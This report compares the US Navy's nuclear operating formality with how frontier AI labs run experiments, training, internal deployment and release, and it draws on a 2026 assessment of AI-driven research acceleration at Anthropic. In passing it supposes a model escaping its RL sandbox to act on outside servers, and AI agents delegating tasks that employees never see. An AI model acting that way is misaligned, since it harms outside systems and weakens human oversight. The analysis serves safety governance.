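# Can nuclear-style operating formality keep pace with AI research?

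## What is operating formality, and how does a frontier AI lab work?

The US Navy first took a nuclear-powered ship, the submarine Nautilus, to sea in 1955. Naval Reactors, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, is the joint Navy and Department of Energy organization responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion. At the end of 2024, it had 97 reactors in operation and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). Its crews work only with qualified people, written procedures, explicit authorization, precise communication and records, a practice called operating formality. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, mostly work differently. They run experiments constantly, compete for customers, and change their plans when a result surprises them. The question is whether such a lab could adopt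 the Navy's way of working and still do research.

When a submarine crew starts the reactor, the officer in charge of the plant orders each step from a written procedure. The operator at the panel repeats the order, carries it out and reports back, and someone logs the time. A former submarine officer recalls in *Risk-Based Thinking* that start-ups "didn't happen that often", and that a turn at the controls was one of the tasks required before standing watch unsupervised. A researcher at an AI lab, by contrast, might launch her tenth experiment of the day after changing one setting in response to the ninth result. Nobody has approved the change, her closest equivalent to a procedure is a script she edited that morning, and if the run goes badly she will kill it and start another.

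### The parts of operating formality

The fullest account of the Navy's method comes from Admiral Hyman Rickover, who headed the program for more than 33 years. In May 1979, two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, he explained to a House subcommittee how he ran it. *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979) is mostly about people and how he trained them.

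Operating formality starts with qualifying the operators. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself, after several of his senior staff had done so. Before joining a ship, operators spent six months studying theory, with about 700 hours in the classroom, and then 26 weeks training on a working reactor on land. There, each student collected about 1,000 instructor signatures, each for demonstrating a piece of knowledge or a task. Officers finished with an eight-hour written exam, a watch that three people graded independently, and an oral board on which any one member could fail the candidate. About 12 percent of officers and 20 percent of enlisted students failed academically. To stay qualified, an engineering officer of the watch, who runs the propulsion plant during a shift, had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month. Everyone also had to requalify every two years, because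 Rickover held that knowledge decays no matter how often a person stands watch.

All this is meant to prepare operators for abnormal conditions, when knowing which switches to throw on a normal day is not enough. Instructors asked students what a step was for and what would happen if they left it out. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program still trains operators this way, with 24 weeks of school and 24 weeks of hands-on training, and still gives Rickover's reason, that operators must understand why they do something as well as what to do.

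Procedures guard against competent operators who improvise. Engineers who know the plant's design write and approve the manuals, and crews follow them to the letter. A graphic of the program's principles from the US military's media service, DVIDS's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program Adm. Rickover Principles*, includes the phrase "verbatim compliance". Drilling Contractor's *Learning from a zero-incident industry* says that in naval practice it was never acceptable to deviate without formal approval from the chain of command. The person at the panel may not know the reason for a step, which may lie in another part of the plant or in a mishap on another ship years ago. Rickover also had the manuals updated constantly, so that lessons from one reactor went into the instructions for all of them.

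Knowing how to do something is separate from having permission to do it now. Four to six weeks before a ship's new reactor core first went critical (reached a self-sustaining chain reaction), a team from Rickover's staff spent several days examining the crew, and the team leader recommended a pass or a fail. Just before the reactor went critical, the head of the shipyard asked for permission by naval message, and Rickover personally gave it. Lower down the chain of command, a ship's commanding officer approved the written guide for each casualty drill (a rehearsed emergency) and then approved each running of the drill, even when the guide had been on file for years. The second approval can prevent an action that is correct on paper but wrong at that moment, for example because a repair team has a valve open.

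Operating formality also covers how people talk. The officer gives an order in set words, the operator repeats it before acting, and the operator reports when it is done. The repetition lets the officer catch a misheard order, and the report means nobody has to assume the order was carried out. Rickover had students practice formal communications and log-keeping from their first training watches. He explained why in an article he wrote in September 1979 for a new magazine for government managers, which Yang reprints in full in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*. If people do not formalize their actions, Rickover wrote, "one can never be sure they are understood or executed".

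Logs and other records are also useful over longer periods. In the same article, Rickover complained that an organization without them depends on individual memory, which is lost when people change jobs. He valued being able to look back years later and find the basis for a decision. A log can also show a gradual trend that no single shift would notice, such as a pump running a little warmer each week.

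Supervision in the Navy's sense includes independent checks and intervention by colleagues, as well as oversight by a superior. Rickover wrote that "even the most dedicated individual makes mistakes", so he wanted an independent source to check all work, including his own. By 1979, examining boards that reported to the fleet commanders, rather than to the ship's captain, carried out over 180 examinations a year, each lasting two to five days. The managers and officers at the training reactors wrote to him weekly about the problems they had found and what they were doing about them. On watch, sailors apply the same idea through what the Navy calls forceful backup, in which anyone who sees a colleague about to make a mistake steps in, regardless of rank.

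The last part is how small faults are handled. One principle on the DVIDS graphic is not "living with" deficiencies. Rickover ran a reporting system that promptly brought him problems with design, equipment, personnel and procedures, along with the corrections required. Immediately after every drill, the monitors met with the operating manuals at hand to work out where people had erred, and the ship's engineer officer then reviewed the results with the watch section. Rickover expected mistakes, and he was trying to prevent the kind of accident that builds up from minor faults everyone has grown used to.

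Formality was only one of nine principles of good management in Rickover's article for managers. The others were ownership, responsibility, attention to detail, priorities, knowing what is going on, hard work, checking up, and facing the facts. He called formality a corollary of checking up, since nobody can check work that left no trace. He also wrote that "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible", and he wanted one nameable person behind every program. A Navy-trained operator writing in Power Magazine lists the seven watchstanding principles that recruits learned: formality, level of knowledge, forceful backup, procedural compliance, questioning attitude, ownership, and integrity. The pairing of procedural compliance with questioning attitude seems deliberate. Crews should question a procedure openly and get it changed rather than quietly do something else.

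Nearly everything in this account comes from the program itself or from people who served in it. It is good evidence of what the Navy intends and teaches, but weaker evidence of how closely tired crews follow the rules. The veterans do remember the same rules that headquarters describes.

### Who Naval Reactors answers to

The program's authority comes from a 1982 presidential order that Congress later wrote into law. The order gives Naval Reactors total responsibility for the Navy's reactors, from research and design to operation and disposal, and for choosing and training personnel. The director, an admiral, is also a deputy administrator in the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. A small headquarters staff makes all major technical decisions and keeps its own representatives in the shipyards and laboratories.

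No outside body licenses the operation of the US Navy's reactors. *How we regulate*, from the Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator, describes the American program as "jointly managed and self-regulated" by the Navy and the nuclear security agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian power stations, does not regulate the operational safety of nuclear submarines. However, Rickover told Congress that the commission and its advisory committee on reactor safety independently reviewed the safety of his ships' operation. The Navy program therefore polices itself under a statute, with strong internal checks and one person held responsible.

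SUBSAFE is the Navy's separate program for certifying that a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding, and it has its own audits. NASA studied the Navy's methods in 2002, and its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) describes plans for the study team to watch a SUBSAFE audit and hold further discussions about Naval Reactors' safety processes. The Department of Energy has written requirements for its own sites on operating formality, which it calls conduct of operations.

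### One model, from first experiment to release

An AI lab's work also has stages, though they overlap more than a reactor's and the details differ from company to company. Following a single model through these stages makes them easier to understand.

Work on a frontier model begins with a few hundred small questions, such as whether a different mix of training text would help or whether a change to the network's structure is worth making. Researchers try each idea on a small model, often for a few hours, and compare the result with a baseline. An iteration is one cycle of changing something, running the experiment, reading the result and choosing the next change, and a lab gets through an enormous number of them. Hardly any of these trials matters individually. If one fails, the researcher deletes it, and the lab has lost some hours of computer time. The exceptions are trials that give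 tools to an already capable model, because the size of such an experiment is a poor guide to what could go wrong.

Pretraining, by contrast, commits thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to a single run, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Even a rich lab starts few runs on this scale. During a run, hardware often fails, and engineers frequently resume training after interruptions or adjust settings. They regularly save a checkpoint, a full copy of the model, so they can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong, although they can't recover the lost time or money. While it trains, the model only makes predictions and doesn't act on anything. The serious irreversible accident at this stage is theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

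The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug or finding something on the web, and software scores the attempts and adjusts the model accordingly. Small RL experiments are as routine as other small trials. The largest runs are rare, and a single large run contains a vast number of attempts. Unlike in the earlier stages, the model now takes actions. It types commands into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain their effects. The lab can return the model to an earlier checkpoint at any time, but that would not undo anything the model had done to an outside server it reached through a hole in the sandbox.

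Alongside training, labs frequently run cheap automated tests of mathematics, coding or honesty on successive checkpoints. They run the full set of tests for dangerous abilities much less often, usually before a release and sometimes with outside testers. A test of hacking skill gives the model tools and a target, so it raises the same worry about the sandbox as training does. A lab can always rerun a flawed test, but a wrong result can cause harm later if managers have relied on it to release a model.

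In internal deployment, the lab's own staff and systems use the model, usually before the public does. Employees may use it all day to write code, search documents or run experiments, and nobody could approve each use. The lab grants new access only rarely, such as when staff first get the model or when someone connects it to a system it could not reach before. An administrator can withdraw a permission in minutes, but finding every change the model made and every password it read while it had that permission may take far longer.

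Release is the last step, and happens a few times a year for major models. A lab can restrict or withdraw a model that it serves from its own machines, although it cannot undo what customers have already done with it. If the lab publishes the weights, people will copy them, and the lab cannot recall the copies.

These stages repeat and overlap. The team goes back to an RL run after a poor evaluation, small trials run constantly, and staff may be using one version while another is in training. Activities within the same stage can also differ in frequency and danger. An RL run may be a two-hour trial on a toy problem or a month-long run with a possible route to the internet, and a rule that covered "RL runs" would treat the two alike.

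### Two claims, and three meanings of "keeping pace"

One claim is that operating formality would cripple AI research. The Navy writes procedures once engineers know how a plant behaves, but researchers run experiments to find out what nobody knows yet. Rickover himself considered putting a reactor in a submarine "almost entirely an engineering problem" rather than a physics problem. On this view, the useful step in research is often one that nobody had planned an hour earlier, and requiring people to plan it, write it down and get a signature would prevent many such steps. The delays would also compound, because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Competitors not bound by the rules would soon have better models, and the slower lab would then have little say in how anyone builds the technology.

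The other claim is that formality need cover only a few high-consequence operations, those whose failure could cause serious harm that is hard to reverse or that reaches people outside the lab. Routine experiments would not need permission. The operations covered might include starting a large RL run that has some path to the internet, granting new permissions to a model in internal deployment, transferring weights to another site, and publishing. These are rare enough that a day of preparation for each would barely affect the schedule, and SUBSAFE is a precedent for applying strict rules within a limited scope. People who hold this view can also quote Rickover on new technology: "at the frontiers of science you must be prepared to accept the discipline". But they also have to address his warning, in the same testimony, against adopting only the parts one likes.

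Both claims could be true, because the first is mostly about the thousands of small iterations and the second is mostly about the handful of large steps. They conflict over whether a lab can tell beforehand which operations belong on the list, and whether rules written for a few operations would stay limited to them.

They also tend to measure different things. "Keeping pace" can mean the number of experiments that a lab completes. Suppose the researcher runs ten 48-minute experiments one after another in an eight-hour day. If each must now wait 15 minutes for a signature, she finishes only seven. If she can run them all at once, the waits overlap and she loses almost no time. If the rules exempt small experiments like hers, she still finishes all ten.

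Pace can also mean the time to the next model, which depends on the critical path, the chain of steps whose total length determines when a project finishes. A two-day review before a sixty-day pretraining run adds about three percent to that stage if everyone has to wait for it, but no time if the engineers are still preparing the data during those two days. A lab may also lose many small experiments and still ship its next model on the planned date, because those experiments were for the model after that.

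A lab could lose its ability to change direction while its experiment totals and release dates still look healthy, because that ability is harder to count. For example, a model might start behaving oddly in the third week of a large run, and the researcher might want to change the scoring that afternoon. If the change means reopening the approval, the team may continue with a plan it no longer believes in because continuing needs no paperwork. A lab could measure its ability to change direction by the time between a surprising result and the first experiment that follows it up. Rickover would have denied that formality makes an organization rigid. His ninth principle, facing the facts, required managers to "brutally" make needed changes whatever the cost and delay, and he told Congress that he had stopped work several times to redesign or rebuild equipment. However, those were decisions by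 the head of the program about hardware that took years to build, while the researcher needs a decision the same afternoon.

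## How far apart are the Navy's program and an AI lab in pace and setting?

Naval Reactors today looks after about a hundred slowly changing machines for one customer that can't take its business elsewhere. If formality works there because the job is easier than an AI lab's, the Navy has little to teach a company that finishes training a new model every month or two. But the program was much less like this in the 1950s, when the same organization was inventing its technology in a hurry.

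### A small program with unusual legal power

The fleet has hardly changed in size for a decade. The program had 97 operating reactors in about 2015, according to an early edition of its report from the Department of Energy. The NRC (2017), the civilian nuclear regulator, reported 101, and the Department of Energy (2021) reported 98. By the end of 2024 the number was 97 again. Over those years the crews added more than a thousand reactor-years of experience, largely on reactors they already knew.

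The Navy's program introduces new reactor designs slowly. Seapower's *Naval Reactors celebrates 75 years* reports 273 reactor plants and 562 reactor cores over the program's first 75 years, with 33 different designs among them, or an average of one new design every two and a quarter years. Making the heavy components of a naval reactor takes even longer, with four to eight years of machining, welding, heat treatment and testing, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started work in 2021, so it has existed for about as long as it takes to make one set of these components. An engineer who would wait years for a replacement part has much more reason to accept a week of review first than a researcher who can rerun a failed experiment tomorrow.

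The safety record is very good, though most of the evidence for it comes from the government that runs the reactors. The NRC's 2017 summary states that in more than 60 years of operation, the program had never had a nuclear accident or a release of radioactivity that would affect human health. The Navy did lose two nuclear submarines in that time, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, but it attributes neither loss to a reactor accident.

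The program's legal position is more unusual than its size. It operates under Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982), which gives the director an eight-year term that the secretaries of the Navy and of Energy can agree to shorten or extend. The director runs the program, sets and enforces its safety standards, and can go directly to either secretary. The statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* keeps the order in force "until changed by law", so a later president can't simply withdraw it. In December 2025, Congress moved that provision to a new place in the federal code without changing its substance.

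Rickover built the program without this charter. The stated purpose of the 1982 order was to preserve the structure, policies and practices the program had already developed, and the historical association NR-HA notes that Rickover never held the Navy staff position the order created. This is mildly encouraging for an AI lab because it means that strict operating habits can come before the law that protects them, though the Navy program's habits depended for three decades on one exceptionally stubborn man.

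It is fair to call the Navy's program a monopoly, though private companies design and make the major components. The program did have a rival in the Soviet Navy, which had its own nuclear submarine at sea by 1958, but the Soviets could not compete with Rickover to supply the U.S. Navy.

### The 1950s

The program dates from 1948 and had a submarine at sea in under seven years. Shipbuilders laid the keel of Nautilus in June 1952, nine months before anyone had run a reactor of its type. The land prototype, built in Idaho inside a section of submarine hull, first went critical in March 1953. Nautilus got under way on nuclear power in January 1955. Ten years after the program began, according to Seapower, the Navy was operating four nuclear submarines and building an aircraft carrier with eight reactor plants.

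The prototype's first long run at full power, in June 1953, doesn't much resemble the regime that Rickover described to Congress in 1979. The engineers had planned a 24-hour run, which gave them the measurements they needed. Rickover told them to keep going for about four days, the time a submarine would take to cross the Atlantic. The naval officer in charge at the site objected, and equipment trouble mounted, but Rickover would not stop, and the plant completed the run. Rickover had changed the plan the same day, as an AI researcher wants to be free to do. However, he had authority over the whole program, and people might tell the story differently if the plant had failed.

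The program also made an expensive wrong guess. Water cooled the reactor in Nautilus, but for the next submarine, Seawolf, the Navy tried liquid sodium, which carries heat well at high temperatures but reacts violently with water. The plant's steam system leaked before the ship joined the fleet in 1957. Rickover concluded that sodium plants were complicated to operate and slow to repair, and at the end of 1958 the ship went back to the yard, where workers replaced its plant with a water-cooled one. From then on the Navy put only water-cooled reactors in its submarines. So the stability that makes the program's procedures practical came partly from its choice to give up a line of research that might have paid off.

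Some of the central formal practices already existed in those years. Rickover was choosing the officers himself, one person was answerable for the result, and the first crew of Nautilus trained on the Idaho prototype before taking the ship to sea. Other practices came later. The Navy's nuclear power school opened in 1956, when there were too many students to train informally, and the fleet's examining boards date from the 1960s. SUBSAFE followed the loss of Thresher, which killed 129 people. The 1979 testimony describes a system that had been maturing for a quarter of a century, so it is poor evidence of how strictly the crews of 1953 worked from written procedures.

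The program's early history therefore shows only that careful selection, training on real equipment and clear personal responsibility were compatible with very fast development of a dangerous technology. The full system of boards, audits and certification came later, so the speed of the 1950s doesn't show that development would have been as fast with that system in place.

Research continued after the design settled. The 1982 order puts the Bettis and Knolls laboratories and the prototype plants directly under the director, and lists research first among the program's technical functions. The results are large but slow to appear. Nautilus needed new fuel after about two years, while the Navy designs its current Virginia-class submarines to run for their whole service lives, around 33 years, on their original fuel.

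The Navy's program makes most of its discoveries in laboratories and test plants, and sailors receive a finished design with a manual. An AI lab has no close equivalent to this handover. The researcher who designs an experiment usually launches it too, on the same computers and often within the hour. Colleagues may start using the resulting model in their own work before anyone has finished studying it. To divide labor as the Navy does, a lab would first have to decide when a model stops being an experiment and becomes equipment.

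### How fast Anthropic was moving in 2026

Anthropic's research pace is the best documented in 2026 because the company let outsiders measure it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. For the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

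METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3. The blogger Zvi quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, that score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

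That interval understates how much the estimate depends on the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later climb. The index also covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, broadly agreed with the conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A doubling is the best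 available estimate, but a much smaller acceleration remains possible.

The frequency of new models is easier to establish. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in 2026, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even if METR's figure is too high, a written procedure that the company reviews once a year would have to cover several generations of model. Anthropic's published estimates of its own acceleration went out of date almost as quickly. Zvi recounts that the company put it at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Opus 5.5, and that METR's figure six weeks later was 1.9.

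Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work has also changed. In 2021, staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company. Later they copied snippets from chatbots, and then they used agents that could edit whole files. By 2026, the agents could run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In May of that year, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025.

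The Navy's kind of formality relies on an officer hearing each order repeated, so it fits awkwardly with delegation between AI agents. When one agent passes a task to another, the employee who made the first request may never see the second instruction. Anthropic staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance and much less from fully autonomous work, so humans still directed most of the research in October 2026. The lab still had people to train and hold responsible, but each of them answered for far more activity than before.

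It is uncertain how much research labor has increased. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase from the doubling in pace that METR reported. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. She treats a model's capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so she attributes it to better methods and estimates that they are improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor has sped up, labor has to increase by the square of the improvement, which gives four to nine times. She settles on roughly ten because ideas also become harder to find as a lab uses up the easy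 ones.

Her answer is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls. The match is weak support, because METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People had answered with little effort, and a faster individual does not mean an equally faster company. Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), made a more cautious calculation from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. He found that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He noted that colleagues disagreed, and that Claude had checked the math but no other person had.

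A researcher who has to stop for one day to wait for a signature loses about ten days' worth of work at the old rate if Cotra is right, or two if the truth is nearer to Kwa's lower bound. These figures hold only if she has nothing else to do while she waits and the reviewer works at the old speed. A reviewer with the same tools might get through the paperwork faster, but may still need almost as long to understand what is about to happen.

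### Which differences matter

The setting matters as well as the pace, because a lab might have time for a procedure and still not know what to write in it.

The Navy can write its procedures because it has seen its machines fail. Its 7,600 reactor-years across 33 designs average about 230 years of operation per design. An AI lab also gathers experience quickly, since a model can attempt an enormous number of tasks in a day, but some of that experience stops applying when the next model arrives, and the lab doesn't know in advance which part. Measuring the new model may not show which part either. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

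Anthropic has already run into this problem with one of its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read the METR report as showing that it already had. A reactor operator whose procedure calls for action at a certain temperature can check a gauge, but the closest equivalent here gave readings between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how the analysts set it up.

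This difficulty affects some operations much more than others. A lab can write down who may copy a new model's weights to another site, and how a second person confirms the destination, without predicting the model's behavior. A procedure for responding to strange behavior in the third week of a training run is much harder to write, because the lab would have to guess what the behavior will be.

Stopping work is sometimes easier to reverse in an AI lab than on a submarine. A submarine that shuts down its reactor under water loses its main source of power, so stopping can itself be dangerous. Because a lab can resume a paused training run from a checkpoint, "stop and ask" is a safer standing instruction for an AI researcher than for a submarine crew.

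Competition makes every delay more damaging to a lab and may also lead it to weaken its promises, though it doesn't make procedures harder to write. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and by November the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The last difference is who can change the rules. Congress would have to act to remove the Navy director's authority. The company that wrote the Responsible Scaling Policy can revise it, as it did in July 2026, and McCandlish, the officer responsible for the policy, is one of the company's founders. Rickover showed in Idaho that concentrated authority need not slow work down, but it also lets a lab's leaders waive a procedure as quickly as they can approve one.

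| Difference | Naval Reactors | Frontier AI lab in 2026 | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change | A new reactor design every two years or so on average; heavy parts take four to eight years to make | At Anthropic, three new models finished training between July and October | Both: reviews cost more progress, and written procedures go out of date sooner |
| Knowledge of failure modes | Thousands of reactor-years on a few dozen related designs | Plenty of experience with each model, but some of it does not carry over to the next | Whether a procedure can be written, especially for responding to new behavior |
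| Competition | One customer and no commercial rival | Several companies competing for customers and investors | Pace |
| Reversibility | Shutting down can endanger the ship; a serious accident is permanent | Most training can resume from a checkpoint; stolen weights and harm to outside systems are permanent | Pace: steps that the lab can undo need less approval beforehand |
| Who decides | One director, with an eight-year term and authority protected by law | Company leaders, under a policy they can revise | Pace, and whether a rule lasts once someone has written it |

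## Why might formality cripple AI research?

Operating formality could slow an AI lab in four ways. Researchers would spend time waiting for approval. To avoid waiting, they might save up their ideas and run fewer, larger experiments. Some research is too new for anyone to write a procedure for it. And staff who see no point in a rule may fill in the forms without thinking about the hazard, so the lab loses time without becoming safer.

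### Waiting for approval

How much waiting for approval slows research depends mostly on how much of the critical path needs approval. Suppose steps needing approval make up a fraction f of the time on the critical path, and approval makes them take s times as long. The rest takes as long as before, so the new total is 1 − f + fs times the old one. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative and don't come from any lab.

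If two days of work in a 100-day project need approval, and approval makes that work take ten times as long (f = 0.02, s = 10), the two days become 20 and the project takes 118 days. If half of the work needs approval (f = 0.5), the same tenfold slowdown makes the project take 550 days. People who expect formality to cripple research and people who expect it to be barely noticeable may therefore agree about how slow approvals are, and disagree only about how much work would need them.

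When AI speeds up the rest of the work, the same approvals slow a project down more in relative terms. If AI makes the work that needs no approval four times faster, that work takes 24.5 days instead of 98, while the steps with approval still take 20. Those steps grow from 17 percent of the project's time to 45 percent. A rival with no approvals that also works four times as fast would finish in 25 days, while the careful lab would need 44.5. The careful lab would then take 78 percent longer than its rival, up from 18 percent. The gap in days would hardly change, from 18 to 19.5, but the rival would do four times as much in each of those days. The difference would return to 18 percent only if the steps with approval also became four times faster.

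The formula treats s as a fixed number, although in practice it depends on how busy the reviewers are. For a single reviewer, when requests arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, queueing theory gives an average time from request to decision of 1/(capacity − arrivals). A reviewer who can handle ten requests a week and receives five gives a decision in 0.2 weeks on average, or one working day. If 9.5 requests arrive each week, the average rises to two weeks, even though each review still takes half a day, and about 19 requests are waiting or under review at any time. If more than ten arrive each week, the backlog keeps growing.

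Keeping the reviewer idle half the time holds the wait down to a day, though a manager might see the idle time as a wasted salary. When the reviewer is near capacity, small changes have a large effect on the wait. Exempting one request in every 19 would reduce arrivals from 9.5 to nine and halve the average wait to one week. A second reviewer working from the same queue would cut it to less than a day. Real requests also bunch up before deadlines, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. And if AI agents help researchers propose more experiments, a review system that worked well in January could be overwhelmed by June even if no rules changed.

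### Larger and rarer experiments

Researchers will adapt to the waits. If each approval takes the same time whatever the size of the experiment, they have a reason to include more work in each request.

For example, a researcher might have eight changes to try, one of which will make the model worse. Each run takes half a day, so she can test the changes one at a time in four days. If she has to wait two days for permission before each run, the same tests take 20 days. She could instead put all eight changes into one run, which takes two and a half days including the wait. But the bad change spoils the result, and to find it she has to test half of the changes, then half of the suspicious half, and so on. That takes three more runs, so she finds it on the tenth day. Or she may give up after the first poor result and discard seven good ideas.

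Bundling several changes into one request could make research more dangerous as well as slower. A reviewer who sees eight changes at once is more likely to overlook the risky one, and if something goes wrong during the run, nobody will know which change to undo. This argument is based only on incentives, and most measurements of what approvals do come from software teams.

If the reviewer will cooperate, the researcher has a better option, which is to ask once for permission to run all eight experiments separately. This takes six days and still shows the effect of each change. However, the reviewer then has to approve the later experiments without knowing how the early results will change them. Bundling is hardly a concern for a lab's largest pretraining runs, which are already huge and rare because of their cost.

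### Work that nobody can write a procedure for

The classic argument that rules suit only some kinds of work comes from Burns and Stalker's *The Management of Innovation* (1961), a study of British firms moving into electronics. The book describes two ways of running a company. A "mechanistic" company divides its work into specialized jobs, each with its own duties and methods. Instructions go down the hierarchy, and only the people at the top are supposed to see the whole. In an "organic" company, people keep redefining their jobs as they talk to one another. Whoever knows most about a problem takes the lead, whatever their rank, and communication between ranks is more like consultation than command.

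Burns and Stalker thought the mechanistic form suited stable conditions and the organic form suited changing ones. Their reason was that "the more definition is given, the more omniscient the management must be". Managers can divide up a task and prescribe the methods only if they already know what the task involves. In the Navy's program they usually do, because the engineers who wrote the manual know more about why a valve matters than the sailor who turns it. In an AI lab, the person who knows most about a strange result is often the researcher who just saw it. If she has to refer the decision to a senior approver, someone who knows less will make it.

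Strict division of labor also makes it unclear who is responsible for problems that span several jobs. A design engineer told Burns and Stalker that once designers had handed a design over to production, the two departments passed responsibility for anything that went wrong back and forth. People treated a design fault as an annoyance caused by whoever reported it. An AI lab could have the same problem if one team designed training runs, another launched them and a third tested the results. The Navy tries to prevent this by making one named person responsible for the whole job.

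The organic form also has drawbacks. Managers in such companies often felt anxious about what they were supposed to be doing, and many longed for more structure. Some researchers at a fast-growing lab might likewise welcome a clear statement of who may start a large run.

More than 25 years after the book came out, the sociologist Gordon Marshall judged that its main findings still seemed robust. But Burns and Stalker were studying how companies cope with new technology and new markets, not what causes accidents. Their theory gives a good reason to expect a thoroughly formal lab to invent less, but it doesn't suggest that an informal lab would keep its accidents small. They also wrote that companies frequently use both forms at once, which supports the idea of a lab with a few formal operations and a lot of informal research.

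Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorts technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. Only the people on the spot can work out what is happening, so they need discretion to investigate. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows quickly from another, with little slack in which to intervene. This requires central control, because everyone has to carry out a rehearsed response immediately, without discussion. Nuclear power stations have both properties, so they need both local discretion and central control. Perrow thought that no organization could fully provide both, and that some serious accidents were therefore normal, meaning that the system's design made them possible however carefully people behaved.

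AI training is complex in Perrow's sense, but its coupling varies. Engineers can pause a pretraining run and think for a day. An RL run in which the model has found a way onto the internet is much more tightly coupled, because the model may take another action on someone else's server at any minute. The researcher then needs freedom to investigate, and the lab needs someone who can cut the connection without calling a meeting.

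These demands conflict less in an AI lab than in a power station. A lab can let anybody on duty stop a run quickly, while leaving the slower decision to restart it or widen the model's access to a few people. A ship's reactor crew can't separate the two so cleanly, because shutting down can itself endanger the ship. The lab's arrangement still depends on somebody noticing a reason to stop.

### When compliance becomes symbolic

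Suppose a lab requires researchers to list possible failures before every run. For a tiny experiment, there may be little to list, so a researcher writes that nothing much can go wrong. She pastes the same sentence into her next two forms, and nothing bad happens. Six months later, someone else pastes it into the form for a large run with access to outside systems. The lab now has a completed form for every run, but no list of possible failures for the run that most needed one.

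The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people depart from a standard, see no immediate harm, and come to treat the departure as normal. Some skeptics in AI safety expect this to usually happen when an organization imports expensive safety practices that don't fit its work, especially if it can't rehearse failures. A secondhand anecdote from a laboratory that handled the COVID virus suggests it can happen even when the rules do fit. Staff had about a month of safety training and had to pass an exam, yet they put off replacing the filters and batteries in their protective suits and stayed up all night to finish experiments.

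Rules can also outlive their purpose. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book on organizations that do hazardous work, includes a story about an inspecting officer who watched a gun crew's drill and asked what one of the men was doing. Nobody knew until a First World War veteran explained that the man was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had. The story may be folklore, but an AI lab would face the same problem much sooner than an army. A check that made sense for one model may be useless two models later. If nobody removes it, researchers learn that some checks serve no purpose and have to guess which ones.

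*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists symbolic risk management, in which people carry out risk management activities as ends in themselves, among the hazards that AI developers share with organizations that have had disasters. One attractive remedy the paper discusses is appointing an official critic to argue against each plan. In experiments, assigned devil's advocates have had limited effect when their dissent wasn't sincere or when the team regarded it as a formality. A critic who lacks information, independence or influence over the decision may only make the review look thorough. Engineers who sincerely believed the Challenger launch was dangerous said so repeatedly, and it still went ahead.

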